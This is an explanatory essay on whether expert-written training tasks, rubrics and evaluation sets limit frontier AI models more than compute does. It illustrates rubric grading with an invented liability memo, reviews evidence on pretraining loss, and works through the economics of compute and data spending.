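# Human-made evaluation sets and training data as a limit on frontier AI models

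## How human work enters the training and testing of AI models

Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, learn in stages, each of which uses material that people have made. They learn first from ordinary text, then from sample answers, then from judgments about which of two answers is better, and most recently from tasks that come with a method for scoring the result. Lawyers, bankers, programmers and other specialists now write much of this later material. Expert data means the tasks, reference answers, scoring rules and judgments that such people produce, whether developers use them for training or testing. Some people in the industry, many of them at companies that sell expert data, hold that this work now limits what models can learn, perhaps more than computing power does.

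### The stages of training

Training begins with pretraining, in which a developer gathers an enormous body of text (web pages, books, computer code) and has a neural network predict each word, or piece of a word, from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, a program adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make later predictions slightly more accurate. People wrote the text, though hardly any of them wrote it to train a model.

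The breadth of that text matters a great deal. In *Sweatshop data is over*, Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025) compare the language model GPT-3 with AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned from games of Go. AlphaGo Zero used more computing power in training, yet it could only play Go, while GPT-3 could write essays, translate and program. They attribute the difference mainly to training data. The contrast is real, though they have a commercial reason to stress data because they write for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories.

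After pretraining alone, a model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Testers dealt with this by putting three to eight or more solved examples before each question so that the model would continue the pattern, as Lambert recalls in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture from a course on post-training (everything that happens to a model after pretraining).

In fine-tuning on demonstrations, people write requests together with the answers they would like to see, and the developer trains the model to reproduce those answers. This is the first stage of training in which people write specifically for the model. The developer can collect only as many demonstrations as the writers can produce, and the writers' skill limits how good the answers are.

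Choosing between two answers is often easier than writing a good one, so in the next stage annotators read two or more answers from the model and mark the one they prefer, sometimes with a single click. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices, and then trains the first model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

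In the newest stage, the score depends on how well the model does a task instead of on a general sense of what people like. Chris Barber and JS Denain interviewed 18 people at start-ups and laboratories about how this works for the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. They write that the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training program uses the scores to make successful approaches more likely. This is the form of reinforcement learning (RL) that matters for expert data. The current wave began with OpenAI's model o1, which was trained on mathematics and programming problems. Those subjects came first because they offer a verifiable reward, meaning that a program can compare an answer with the known solution or run the code to see whether it passes its tests.

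People no longer have to write the answers at this stage. They write the problem and a way to judge the answers, and the model produces as many attempts as the developer can afford. Most professional work has no answer key, since something like a legal memo can be good or bad in many ways. For such work, developers turned to rubrics, which are lists of written criteria, often weighted, that a second AI model checks one by one. According to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), rubrics extend reinforcement learning beyond subjects with checkable answers, but make it depend heavily on the quality of the checker.

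In practice, laboratories mix the stages. Barber and Denain report that laboratories also collect successful attempts at tasks and feed them back to a model as demonstrations. This requires only one good attempt, whereas reinforcement learning needs several attempts with different scores and a grader that can tell them apart. A start-up founder told them that laboratories behind the frontier rely more on demonstrations because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to run.

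### Tasks, graders and environments

Usage in the industry is loose, so a few terms need fixing. A task is an instruction to the model together with a grader that scores the result. A grader is whatever does the scoring. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the company that makes the Claude models, sorts graders by what they run on:

- A program is fast and cheap and gives the same verdict every time, but it can reject good answers in an unexpected form. On one test a program marked "96.12" wrong because it expected "96.124991…".
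- A model applying a rubric copes with open-ended work, though its verdicts vary and somebody has to check them against those of human experts.
- A human expert is the standard for the other two, and is slow and expensive.

An RL environment is the simulated workplace, software or set of files in which a model attempts tasks during reinforcement learning. It determines which actions the model can take and what effects they have. Barber and Denain give the example of a copy of Airbnb with realistic listings, where the model might have to find the cheapest two-bedroom flat in a city for certain dates. The model clicks and types, and the grader checks its answer. Another example is a code repository with a bug, where the grader runs the tests. A simulated spreadsheet program can be used for hundreds of tasks, while a programming environment often has only one.

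An evaluation set, or eval, is a collection of tasks used to measure a model rather than train it. A benchmark is an evaluation set for comparing models, usually with published scores. For example, SWE-bench Verified consists of reported bugs in popular Python projects, and a solution counts only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking others.

In Mechanize's *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code*, a recorded conversation among three of the company's staff, the engineer Stephen Yang says an evaluation consists of an instruction, a setting in which the model works, and a grader. An RL environment has the same three components, but in training an algorithm uses the grader's score to change the model's parameters. In an evaluation, a researcher uses the score to decide things such as which training method to keep.

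Buyers therefore want different things from training tasks and evaluation tasks. A training algorithm learns little from any single task, so it needs many different ones, and Ege Erdil, Mechanize's technical chief, says that a training run typically uses each task only a couple of times. Researchers learn from far fewer tasks but need less noise, and they rerun the same tasks constantly. A laboratory may have hundreds of internal versions of a model for every one it releases, and it may run each evaluation task dozens of times to detect a small improvement between two versions. Erdil concludes that laboratories should, and do, pay more per task for evaluations. Mechanize stands to gain from that conclusion, but Lambert similarly says that a good internal evaluation reduces noise in the signals researchers use to compare training runs.

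Human-written tasks are often used for both training and testing. In *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained an open-weight model, Kimi-K2.7, on 1,465 tasks that experts had written about long professional documents. They then tested it on 100 separate expert-written tasks from the benchmark *GDP.pdf*. Each task in both sets had a document, a question and an expert's rubric. After two rounds of training, the share of test answers that met every criterion rose from 11.0% to 24.5%. All three researchers work at Surge AI, which sells such data, so they had an interest in a positive result.

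The same task can be used to train a model or to test one, but it works as a test only as long as nobody trains a model on it. Benchmark makers therefore guard against their tasks being used for training. For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) released 1,100 legal and financial tasks to the public and kept another set private to check for models trained on the public ones.

### A worked example: the liability memo

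In this invented example, a data company asks a commercial lawyer for a task based on work she has done. She recalls a dispute and changes the names and figures. In her version, a retailer's online shop went down for two days from 3 March 2026 because its hosting supplier had let a server fail. The retailer puts its loss at $5 million. She instructs the model to write a memo of at most one page to the retailer's head of legal, stating the most the retailer can recover under the contract's liability cap and the last day it can give notice of a claim.

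Next she prepares the files, and spreads the answer across them.

- The hosting agreement, 42 pages long, caps the supplier's liability at the fees that the retailer paid in the twelve months before the failure. It requires written notice within 30 days, lifts the cap in a case of gross negligence, and forbids the retailer to withhold fees during a dispute.
- An amendment from 2025 raises the cap to 150% of those fees.
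- A ledger for the twelve months shows invoices of $2.4 million, of which the retailer has paid $2.0 million.
- In an email, one of the supplier's engineers tells the retailer's IT manager that his superiors had ignored his warnings about the server.

Her reference answer is short. The cap is 150% of $2.0 million, or $3.0 million. It does not apply if the supplier was grossly negligent, and the engineer's email is evidence that it was. Notice must go out by 2 April, and the retailer should keep paying its bills in the meantime.

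Writing the rubric takes more thought. The lawyer uses the scale from *PRBench*, which gives each criterion a nonzero whole-number weight from −10 to +10. Weights of 8 to 10 are for points without which the answer fails, 4 to 7 for points that strengthen it substantially, and 1 to 3 for refinements. Negative weights are for faults. *PRBench* also requires each criterion to test one thing, to contain all the information needed to decide whether an answer meets it, and to be something most readers would judge the same way. Her first criterion therefore gives the figure, because "States the correct cap" would leave the grader to work out the law for itself.

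A model gives two answers. Answer A is one page long and gets the figure and the date right, but it omits gross negligence. Answer B covers gross negligence and the email behind it, but it mistakes the fees invoiced for the fees paid and arrives at $3.6 million. It is also two pages long and advises the retailer to stop paying the supplier.

| Criterion | Weight | Met by A? | Met by B? |
|---|---|---|---|
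| States that the cap limits recovery to $3.0 million | +10 | yes | no |
| Names the 2025 amendment as the source of the 150% cap | +7 | yes | yes |
| Gives 2 April 2026 as the last day for written notice | +9 | yes | yes |
| States that the cap does not apply if the supplier was grossly negligent | +7 | no | yes |
| Points to the engineer's email as evidence of ignored warnings | +4 | no | yes |
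| Runs to no more than one page | +3 | yes | no |
| Advises the retailer to withhold fees, which the agreement forbids | −8 | no | yes |

The score is the sum of the weights of the criteria an answer meets, divided by the sum of the positive weights, which is 40 here.

Answer A: (10 + 7 + 9 + 3) / 40 = 29 / 40 = 0.725

Answer B: (7 + 9 + 7 + 4 − 8) / 40 = 19 / 40 = 0.475

If the memo belongs to an evaluation set, a researcher averages these figures with the scores on other tasks. If it belongs to a training set, the algorithm makes the model more likely to write memos like A and less likely to write memos like B.

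The ranking depends partly on the lawyer's choices, and a different but also plausible rubric would have reversed it. Despite its faults, Answer B includes the one argument that could win the retailer its whole $5 million. If the lawyer had given that point +10 and left out the criterion about withholding fees, B would have come out ahead, with 30 / 43 (0.698) against 29 / 43 (0.674), and training would have pushed the model in the opposite direction.

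Evaluators must also choose how to combine the criteria into a score. A strict rule passes only answers that meet every criterion, so memos A and B both fail. Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) rank models by this rule in *APEX-Agents*, a benchmark from the data company Mercor, because they consider every criterion in their rubrics essential to the client. In January 2026, the best model they tested completed 24.0% of the tasks under the strict rule and met 39.5% of the criteria on an average task. For training, they consider the share of criteria met more informative because it rewards partial progress. Under the strict rule, a model would learn nothing from the two memos, since both would score zero. The benchmark *GDP.pdf* (2026), also from Surge AI, reports both measures.

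Mehta and colleagues trained on partial credit, using a coarser scale than the lawyer's. Their positive criteria weigh 1.0, 0.6 or 0.3, depending on how surely missing one would make the answer fail, and each fault subtracts 0.6. They say an answer has "dodged a bullet" when it avoids a likely error that the instruction does not mention, and they give no credit for this. An answer whose faults outweigh its merits scores zero, but in *PRBench* a single answer can score below zero, and only the model's average has a minimum of zero.

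Seven criteria is a typical number for a rubric. In the collection behind the training tasks of Mehta and colleagues, 37% of rubrics have between six and ten criteria, and the mean is about eleven. Rubrics in *APEX-Agents* average four, and those in *PRBench* have ten to thirty. One *PRBench* rubric concerns a client in New Hampshire who filmed a police officer and is charged with felony wiretapping. It gives 10 points for citing *Glik v. Cunniffe*, the leading federal case in that region on recording the police, and deducts points for citing *State v. Gerring*. A grader could apply this rubric without legal training, but writing it almost certainly required some.

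A model, rather than an expert, normally grades the attempts, because training can require thousands of judgments. The model reads each answer and marks yes or no for each criterion. Akyürek and colleagues compared three such models with experts who graded the same answers, and found that two of the three agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

The files can take more work to create than the rubric. For *APEX-Agents*, teams of bankers, consultants and lawyers spent five to ten days on a fictional project, taking roles such as partner or associate, with one person playing the client. They created the emails, spreadsheets and slide decks that such a project would leave behind, 166 files on average. They then wrote the tasks, about fifteen per project.

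### From crowd workers to specialists

Work of this kind is recent. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, says that from 2020 large crowds wrote demonstrations and picked the better of two answers, which helped developers get from GPT-3 to ChatGPT and GPT-4. Heading into 2024, he says, the laboratories began to look for software engineers, doctors, lawyers and bankers instead, first to write rubrics for AI research assistants that search the web, and then to build whole environments. Besiroglu and colleagues describe the older work as monotonous labelling by low-skill workers, often for a few dollars an hour. They argue that it was enough while models still lacked the basics.

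Foody and Mechanize both sell what replaced it, but public benchmarks support their account. A typical question in MMLU, a standard test of the early 2020s, asks for American GDP per head in 1850 and offers four choices; Lambert calls it closer to internet trivia than to intelligence. As models caught up with the people who could write each test, test makers turned to people with more expertise. They went to graduate students and professors for harder questions, and GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of office work, takes its tasks from professionals with an average of 14 years in their industry.

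Besiroglu and colleagues also expected full-time specialists to replace contractors, because a task that imitates months of work needs months of steady attention. The evidence for this is mixed. The 256 experts behind *APEX-Agents* came from Mercor's marketplace, and Foody says experts worked 2.5 million hours through his company's network in a single quarter.

Several kinds of organisation now do this work. Most of the trade happens in private, so Barber and Denain's interviews give the best view of it. Specialised start-ups build little besides environments. Older data companies such as Mercor, Surge and Turing used to sell mainly labels and sample answers but now sell environments too; their advantage, one founder said, is that "they have the guys". Software companies are natural partners for tasks set in their own products, and Barber and Denain think firms such as Benchling, which makes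 software for biologists, probably help the AI laboratories they work with to build such tasks. The laboratories also employ their own teams, which saves them the vendor's margin and keeps their training plans secret. One founder had recently seen "substantially more in-housing".

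## What it means to call human data a bottleneck

An input to a frontier model is a bottleneck if one more dollar spent on it would raise the model's performance more than a dollar spent on any other input. Developers need chips, electricity, researchers and text as well as expert data, so needing expert data does not by itself make it a bottleneck. But a laboratory may owe most of its models' ability to computing power (compute, for short) and still gain more from its next million dollars by paying lawyers to write tasks.

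Human data can be the bottleneck in one subject and not in another. *Expert Data as the Bottleneck in AI Training*, an essay from AfterQuery, a company that sells such data, gives the example of R1, a model that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released in early 2025. Reinforcement learning made R1 much better at mathematics, but on software engineering tests it barely improved on DeepSeek's previous model, because DeepSeek had done little large-scale reinforcement learning on software tasks. A program can generate millions of mathematics problems and check the answers within minutes, whereas a realistic software task needs tests written by someone who knows how the code should behave. On this account, more compute would have kept improving R1 at mathematics, but improving it at software required more tasks. A model can also take minutes or hours to attempt a software task, which uses machine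 time, so even in this example data was not the only limit.

AfterQuery also argues that compute is no longer the bottleneck in general, because the leading laboratories all have enough of it. Whether they have enough is the wrong test. If more compute still improves the models, as the laboratories' rapid purchases suggest, then buying compute and buying human data are both useful, and what matters is how much each improves a model per dollar. AfterQuery gives no figures for this.

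### Text, training tasks and evaluation sets

People in the industry use "data" to mean at least three things, each of which can run short independently: human text for pretraining, expert-written tasks for reinforcement learning, and evaluation sets good enough to guide research.

Pretraining text already exists, and developers who want more have to find it, license it or make better use of what they have. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) point out that pretraining had the whole internet to draw on, while reinforcement learning needs a steady stream of tasks, most of which people must write from scratch. A shortage of tasks therefore means that people cannot write good ones fast enough, whereas a shortage of text would mean that a fixed stock is running out.

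Evaluation sets can be scarce even where training tasks are plentiful. Suppose a laboratory has ten thousand contract-law tasks that are good enough for training but too noisy to show which of two similarly effective training methods produced the better model. A hundred very accurate tasks would help its researchers compare the methods much more than another ten thousand of the same quality. Data can therefore be a bottleneck for evaluation without being one for training, or the reverse, and the evidence on each is quite different.

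### The supply of human text

The oldest of these worries is that training text will run out. In the 2024 version of *Will we run out of data?*, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI forecast that, if trends continued, between 2026 and 2032 developers would be training models on datasets about as large as the entire stock of public human text. AfterQuery cites Epoch AI's estimate as "around 2028" and quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, saying in 2024 that pretraining would end because "we have but one internet".

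The forecast window has now opened, and there is new evidence on how pretraining is going. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the pretraining loss of the company's models going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text that it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. The tester gives the model the start of a text and looks up the probability that the model assigned to the token (the word or piece of a word) that actually came next. The tester repeats this for every token, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results:

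log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Suppose a model assigned probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 to the correct token at three successive points. The negative logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22. Their average is 0.77, compared with zero for a perfect predictor.

OpenAI's early models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored about 0.99 and 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and a model at about 0.76 was the first to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These scores correspond to typical (geometric mean) probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token.

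Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. These rates come from *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR that fitted two straight lines to the figures for 13 models. METR now estimates that loss fell four to ten times as fast, depending on how one fits the trend, according to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Anthropic published its own curve in December. METR thinks that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though the change is less clear, and warns against comparing the two curves directly because the companies measured loss on different text.

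Whatever the exact factor, these figures suggest that a lack of text had not halted pretraining by 2026, and Raschka reads them the same way. They are weaker evidence about how much text is left. OpenAI measured loss on its own code, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the sample was small and that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts Ord's explanation but does not rule it out.

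Another, more mundane explanation for the sudden drop is that OpenAI was catching up. Mowshowitz notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Kourabi and Patel had already reported in January 2026 that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and that it had since fixed its problems with pretraining. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) attributes the drop to OpenAI solving those problems, applying two years of accumulated research at once, and then using compute that it had not been able to use before. If so, the steep part of the curve may not last, but the long flat part would still have come from trouble with training rather than a lack of text.

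Developers can also get more out of text without finding more of it. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one public model recipe and one public text collection from each of several years between 2019 and 2025. They trained small models on different combinations of the two and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text had the same effect as multiplying compute by 12.0, while replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 one was equivalent to a factor of only 3.7. The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The later collections came from scrapes of the whole internet, which their makers filtered with models trained to predict which pages would help.

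Patel and Han's largest runs used about 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, which is tiny by current standards, and they think that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well. They also point out that nobody is producing another internet, and that selecting from a fixed collection can improve it only so far. Text written by models might extend the supply, but they did not test this. The forecast by Villalobos and colleagues may therefore still prove right about the stock of human-written text, but the stall in pretraining that many people expected to accompany it has not happened so far.

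Pretraining loss is measured before reinforcement learning begins, so none of this settles whether expert tasks are scarce. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, makes this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* about the loss curve he published for the company. He adds, as Techkoll reports, that large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains in capability with almost no change in loss. The reverse seems to have happened in 2026, when OpenAI's loss fell sharply but two indexes that combine many benchmark results, Epoch AI's and METR's, showed no matching jump. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long written reasoning, so that benchmark scores can rise while loss stays level.

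In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, a post from November 2026, Ivanov roughly estimates how much progress does not come from pretraining. Ivanov predicted the scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models on Epoch AI's index from the loss of the underlying pretrained model and the release date. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models of the period improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of that improvement (52%, with a range of 35% to 75%) did not require better prediction of text. Expert tasks can account for only some of that half, because better training methods and more compute for reinforcement learning also raise scores at a given loss. Ivanov is unsure whether the result holds for the closed models at the frontier.

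### Compute and data as complements

Sellers of expert data seldom say that compute is unimportant. They usually say that compute without good tasks is wasteful, which is a claim that the two are complements, meaning that each becomes more valuable when there is more of the other. A made-up formula shows how strong this effect can be. Let C be the amount of compute, D the amount of data, and

output = 1 / (0.5/C + 0.5/D)

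The laboratory in this illustration has a lot of compute (C = 4) and little data (D = 1).

| | Compute C | Data D | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 | 1 | 1.60 |
| Twice the compute | 8 | 1 | 1.78 |
| Twice the data | 4 | 2 | 2.67 |
| Unlimited compute | no limit | 1 | 2.00 |

Doubling compute (C) raises output by 11%, while doubling data (D) raises it by 67%. Even unlimited compute would raise output by less than doubling the data does, because increasing C does not reduce the term 0.5/D.

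But the definition of a bottleneck is in terms of dollars, so prices also matter. At the starting point, a small extra amount of data adds 16 times as much output as the same amount of compute, because the gain from each input is proportional to one over the square of its quantity (1 for data and 1/16 for compute). Data is therefore the better purchase unless a unit of it costs more than 16 times as much as a unit of compute. If it does, compute is the bottleneck, even though the laboratory has four times as much of it.

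The result also depends on which formula is used. If the two inputs were substitutes, with output equal to 0.5C + 0.5D, the same laboratory's output would start at 2.5. Doubling compute would raise it to 4.5, while doubling data would raise it only to 3.0. Real training presumably lies between the two formulas, and exactly where depends partly on whether laboratories can turn compute into usable tasks by having models write them.

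The complements view fits what people in the trade report. Barber and Denain write that without diverse, high-quality tasks, extra compute for reinforcement learning risks being wasted, and they call creating tasks "a key bottleneck". But they base this judgment on interviews, many with people who build environments for a living. Neither they nor the sellers have published an experiment in which a laboratory varied tasks and compute separately at the frontier and measured the effect of each.

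### The compute that one task uses

*Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, by Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), is the best-known attempt to put a number on the argument. They reason that a laboratory should not save a few hundred dollars on a task and then spend thousands of dollars of compute training on it. They run Mechanize, which sells the kind of expensive task they recommend.

The cost estimate assumes that an attempt at a training task will run to 500,000 tokens within a year. A model working on a typical task from SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of Python bugs, produced a transcript of about 20,000 tokens. The training tasks that Mechanize saw in August 2025 already ran to about 100,000, and Epoch AI had found that transcripts were growing fivefold a year. The estimate also assumes 64 attempts, as in the training of DeepSeek's R1, and a price of $15 per million tokens, the rate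 xAI charged outside customers for text from Grok 4.

One attempt: 500,000 tokens × $15 per million = $7.50

One training run: $7.50 × 64 attempts = $480

Five uses of the task: $480 × 5 = $2,400

From this they predicted that laboratories would soon pay a few thousand dollars for each task. The same calculation, with transcripts of 100,000 tokens, gives their figure of about $500 for August 2025.

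The price per token is the most doubtful of these inputs. Erdil and colleagues defend it as an opportunity cost, because a chip used for training cannot serve a customer who would have paid $15 per million tokens. That is right if customers are waiting for every spare chip. If a company would have to cut its prices to sell more, the true cost is closer to the cost of running the chips, and the price customers pay could easily be three times that. A transcript also normally includes files and test results that the model only reads, which costs less than writing. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out the compute used to update the model's parameters after the attempts.

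Token counts vary even more. Many training tasks, such as filling in a form, take fewer than half a million tokens, while an attempt at a hard programming task can take millions. The assumption of 64 attempts looks safer, since Barber and Denain's interviewees talked about 64 or 128.

The table shows how much the result changes when the price or the length of an attempt varies, with 64 attempts and five uses in every case.

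| Assumption | One run | Five uses |
|---|---|---|
| As Erdil and colleagues have it | $480 | $2,400 |
| True cost is a third of the price | $160 | $800 |
| 100,000 tokens per attempt | $96 | $480 |
| Both of these changes | $32 | $160 |
| 2 million tokens per attempt, full price | $1,920 | $9,600 |

Two reasonable changes cut the estimate to a fifteenth of its original value, and another quadruples it. The calculation therefore works better for a particular kind of task, such as a long programming job, than as an average for everything that laboratories train on.

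Five uses is also a defensible guess. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI bought copies of hundreds of websites as one-time purchases and reuses them for later models. But tasks become less useful as models learn to solve them. Laboratories use evaluation tasks far more often, because they rerun them on many versions of a model. At $7.50 an attempt, running one task 24 times on each of 100 versions would cost $18,000.

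A critic could accept the direction of the argument and still think that its step from compute per task to spending per task overstates spending on the average environment by about ten times. Besides short tasks and marked-up prices, the reason is that laboratories can buy compute from an established industry, while nobody can multiply the production of good environments in a few months. Spending on environments might therefore be a tenth of spending on the compute used to train on them. Barber and Denain's interviews give this some support, since most of the task prices quoted were below Mechanize's "few thousand dollars".

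Even if compute and data are complements, a laboratory need not spend equally on them either. Erdil and colleagues compare cheap tasks to cheap tyres on a Ferrari. The comparison is fair, but a Ferrari's owner still spends less on tyres than on the car. In the formula above, a laboratory with a fixed budget does best when the ratio of its compute spending to its data spending equals the square root of the ratio of their unit prices. If a unit of compute costs 16 times as much as a unit of data, the laboratory does best by spending four dollars on compute for every dollar on data. As long as those prices hold, a larger budget raises both kinds of spending in proportion, as Mechanize predicts, and the ratio stays at four to one.

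### Data's small share of the budget

Company-wide spending totals raise a similar doubt. Barber and Denain cite a report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in the year from September 2025. They compare this with a projection that OpenAI would spend around $19 billion on R&D compute in 2026, roughly double the 2025 figure. They conclude that compute spending would far exceed environment spending even after allowing for the difference in size between the two companies.

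Figures for a single company give a slightly higher share. AfterQuery puts OpenAI's 2025 data budget at around $1 billion, a little over a tenth of the roughly $9.5 billion its research compute would have cost that year. AfterQuery also cites a projection of roughly $8 billion for 2030, or growth of about 52% a year. Compute spending was growing at about 100% a year, so data spending would shrink relative to compute for as long as that pace continued.

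The objection is that companies don't act as if data were what they lacked most. If it were, they would move money from chips to experts who produce data until an extra dollar spent on either helped equally.

Part of the reply is that data's small share of the budget is weak evidence of what another dollar spent on data would be worth. A car factory that has run out of a two-dollar part gains more from buying the part than from buying another robot, even though robots make up far more of its costs. By the square-root rule, a laboratory would be right to spend nineteen times as much on compute as on data if a unit of compute cost 361 times as much as a unit of data. At other prices, the same ratio could mean that it was giving its models too few tasks. Nobody outside the laboratories knows those prices, or even what the right units would be, so the ratio cannot show whether data is a bottleneck.

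The manager in the factory example can order the missing part today, but good tasks take longer to obtain because they require skilled people, supervision and checking. Barber and Denain's interviewees describe the difficulty of producing more tasks without losing quality as the main limit on their business. If they are right, laboratories may be spending little on data because extra money would not buy more good tasks, at least not soon, even though another good task would be worth a great deal.

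Such an input is not a bottleneck by the definition at the start of this section, since spending another dollar on it has little effect, but most people would still say that it limits progress. The two meanings lead to different advice. If laboratories lack money, they should raise their data budgets. If they lack time and organisation, a bigger budget mainly drives up prices and lets in bad tasks, so they should get better at recruiting, managing and checking instead. Sellers tend to ignore this difference, perhaps because bigger budgets are good for their business.

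The prices investors pay for data companies do not settle whether human data is the bottleneck. AfterQuery points to the $14.3 billion Meta paid in June 2025 for 49% of Scale AI, then the largest data-labelling company, as a sign that the market regards expert data as the bottleneck. The deal also brought Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, to Meta to lead its superintelligence effort. According to Kourabi and Patel, several other laboratories mostly stopped buying from Scale afterwards because they did not want Meta to see what data they were requesting. The price reflects strong demand for data and for the people who know how to produce it. But the laboratories were spending much more on chips at the time, which by the same reasoning would make compute the bottleneck.

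### Foody's argument and its premises

Another argument for the bottleneck is based on what models can learn rather than what laboratories spend. In June 2025, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2025), argued in *Welcome to The Era of Evals* that the main barrier to using AI agents throughout the economy is "building evals for everything". Mercor recruits the experts who would build those evals. The essay is short and polemical, but its argument has four premises, one of them unstated.

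1. **Reinforcement learning can master whatever people can measure.** Foody writes that it is becoming so effective that "models will be able to saturate any evaluation". Saturation is the point at which models score so high on an evaluation set that it no longer tells them apart.
2. **Little valuable work has a measure.** The academic tests that laboratories aim for, Foody says, do not reflect what consumers and companies want. Mathematics, programming and games are easy to score, while investment memos, legal briefs and therapy are not.
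3. **People must write the missing measures.** Experts often disagree about what a good result looks like, and Foody thinks that rubrics can capture their opinions well enough to train on.
4. **Skill does not spread far to work that nobody has measured.** Foody never says this outright, but the conclusion depends on it. If training on law and banking also made models good at insurance and logistics, nobody would need evaluations for everything.

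Foody uses "evals" to mean both training tasks and tests, so the argument covers two of the three kinds of scarcity. It is not about running out of text. Foody claims that models learn far more per example from this kind of human work than from pretraining, demonstrations or preference judgments.

Foody qualifies the third premise most. He expects AI systems eventually to learn from real-world results, such as pupils' rising test scores or closed sales, but thinks they will still need people to judge the steps along the way, much as a new salesperson learns from colleagues and not only from lost deals. He also argues that companies have an economic reason to pay for such work, because they now pay every time a task is repeated but would pay only once for an environment that teaches a model to do it.

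Each of the four premises could fail on its own. If reinforcement learning stopped short of mastery on some measured tasks, writing more of them would help less than Foody hopes. If existing measures already covered most valuable work, or if models could write the missing ones, demand for experts would shrink. If skill carried over widely between tasks, a modest collection from a few occupations might be enough. Even if all four held, they would show only that models cannot do most jobs well without new measures. A laboratory deciding where to spend its next dollar would still have to compare prices, including what those measures cost and how much compute it takes to learn from them.

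Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI who did not sell data, had made a similar argument two months earlier in the essay *The Second Half* (2025). He argued that for decades the field had rewarded people more for inventing better training methods than for creating benchmarks. He thought that deciding what to measure would now matter more than inventing further methods, because large-scale pretraining, combined with reasoning and reinforcement learning, had become a general recipe for beating benchmarks. He pointed out that AI had beaten people at chess, Go and a range of examinations without much visible effect on the economy, and he blamed this partly on tests that do not resemble work.

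Yao thus agrees with Foody's first premise and largely with the second, but differs on what is wrong with the existing measures. Foody thinks there are too few of them, covering too few kinds of work. Yao objects to the assumptions behind nearly all of them. Benchmarks typically run without human participation, even though someone in customer service talks to the customer throughout. Benchmarks also treat each task as separate and average the scores, even though an engineer gets better at working on the same code over a year.

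Yao and Foody disagree more on the fourth premise. Yao was optimistic because reinforcement learning had begun to generalise, so that one recipe could handle software, mathematics and computer use, which had each once needed a separate method. This does not refute Foody, because a general recipe might still need separate tasks for every occupation. But Yao was asking for new kinds of evaluation, which a fairly small number of researchers could design. Foody's programme needs experts in every field to write tasks in bulk, and Mercor's business is to supply those experts.

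## Evaluation sets as specifications

Foody also makes the case for evaluations with the slogan "Evals are the new PRD". In a PRD, or product requirements document, a product manager tells engineers what a product must do and how they will know it is finished. The engineers turn the document into code, which from then on determines what the product does.

A language model learns to write good legal memos through training, not from explicit code. In reinforcement learning, a requirement that doesn't affect the score has no influence on the model, however clearly somebody wrote it down. Elezea's *Evals Are the New PRD*, a blog post about product management, draws a practical conclusion that it credits to the evaluation company Braintrust. The manager tells the engineers, "Here is the eval. Make this number go up," and the eval serves as both the specification and the acceptance test.

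One can accept a modest version of this claim and still reject an ambitious one. The modest version is that, when a model learns its behaviour, a set of tasks and graders is the most exact description anyone has of what the developer wants. Foody's programme depends on the ambitious version, which is that experts can make this description complete enough that a model with a high score can do the job.

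### Prose, examples and graded tests

The lawyer who wrote the liability task had other ways to tell a developer what she wants. She could have described a good memo in prose or handed over fifty memos she admired.

| Specification | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Written prose | The purpose of the work, and general rules that reach cases nobody foresaw | What words like "brief" mean, and which rule gives way when two conflict |
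| Examples | Length, tone, layout and level of detail, including habits the expert could not put into words | Which features of the examples matter, and how bad it is to miss one |
| Graded tests | The score of an answer to each task, and so the cost of each fault | Whatever no criterion mentions, and cases unlike the tasks |

When aims conflict, only the graded test determines which takes priority. The lawyer wants a one-page memo, but she also wants every argument that could help the client. Under her rubric, a memo loses 3 points for a second page and 11 for leaving out gross negligence and the engineer's email, so a model that can't fit them on one page should use a second. She may have set these weights without ever thinking about the trade-off.

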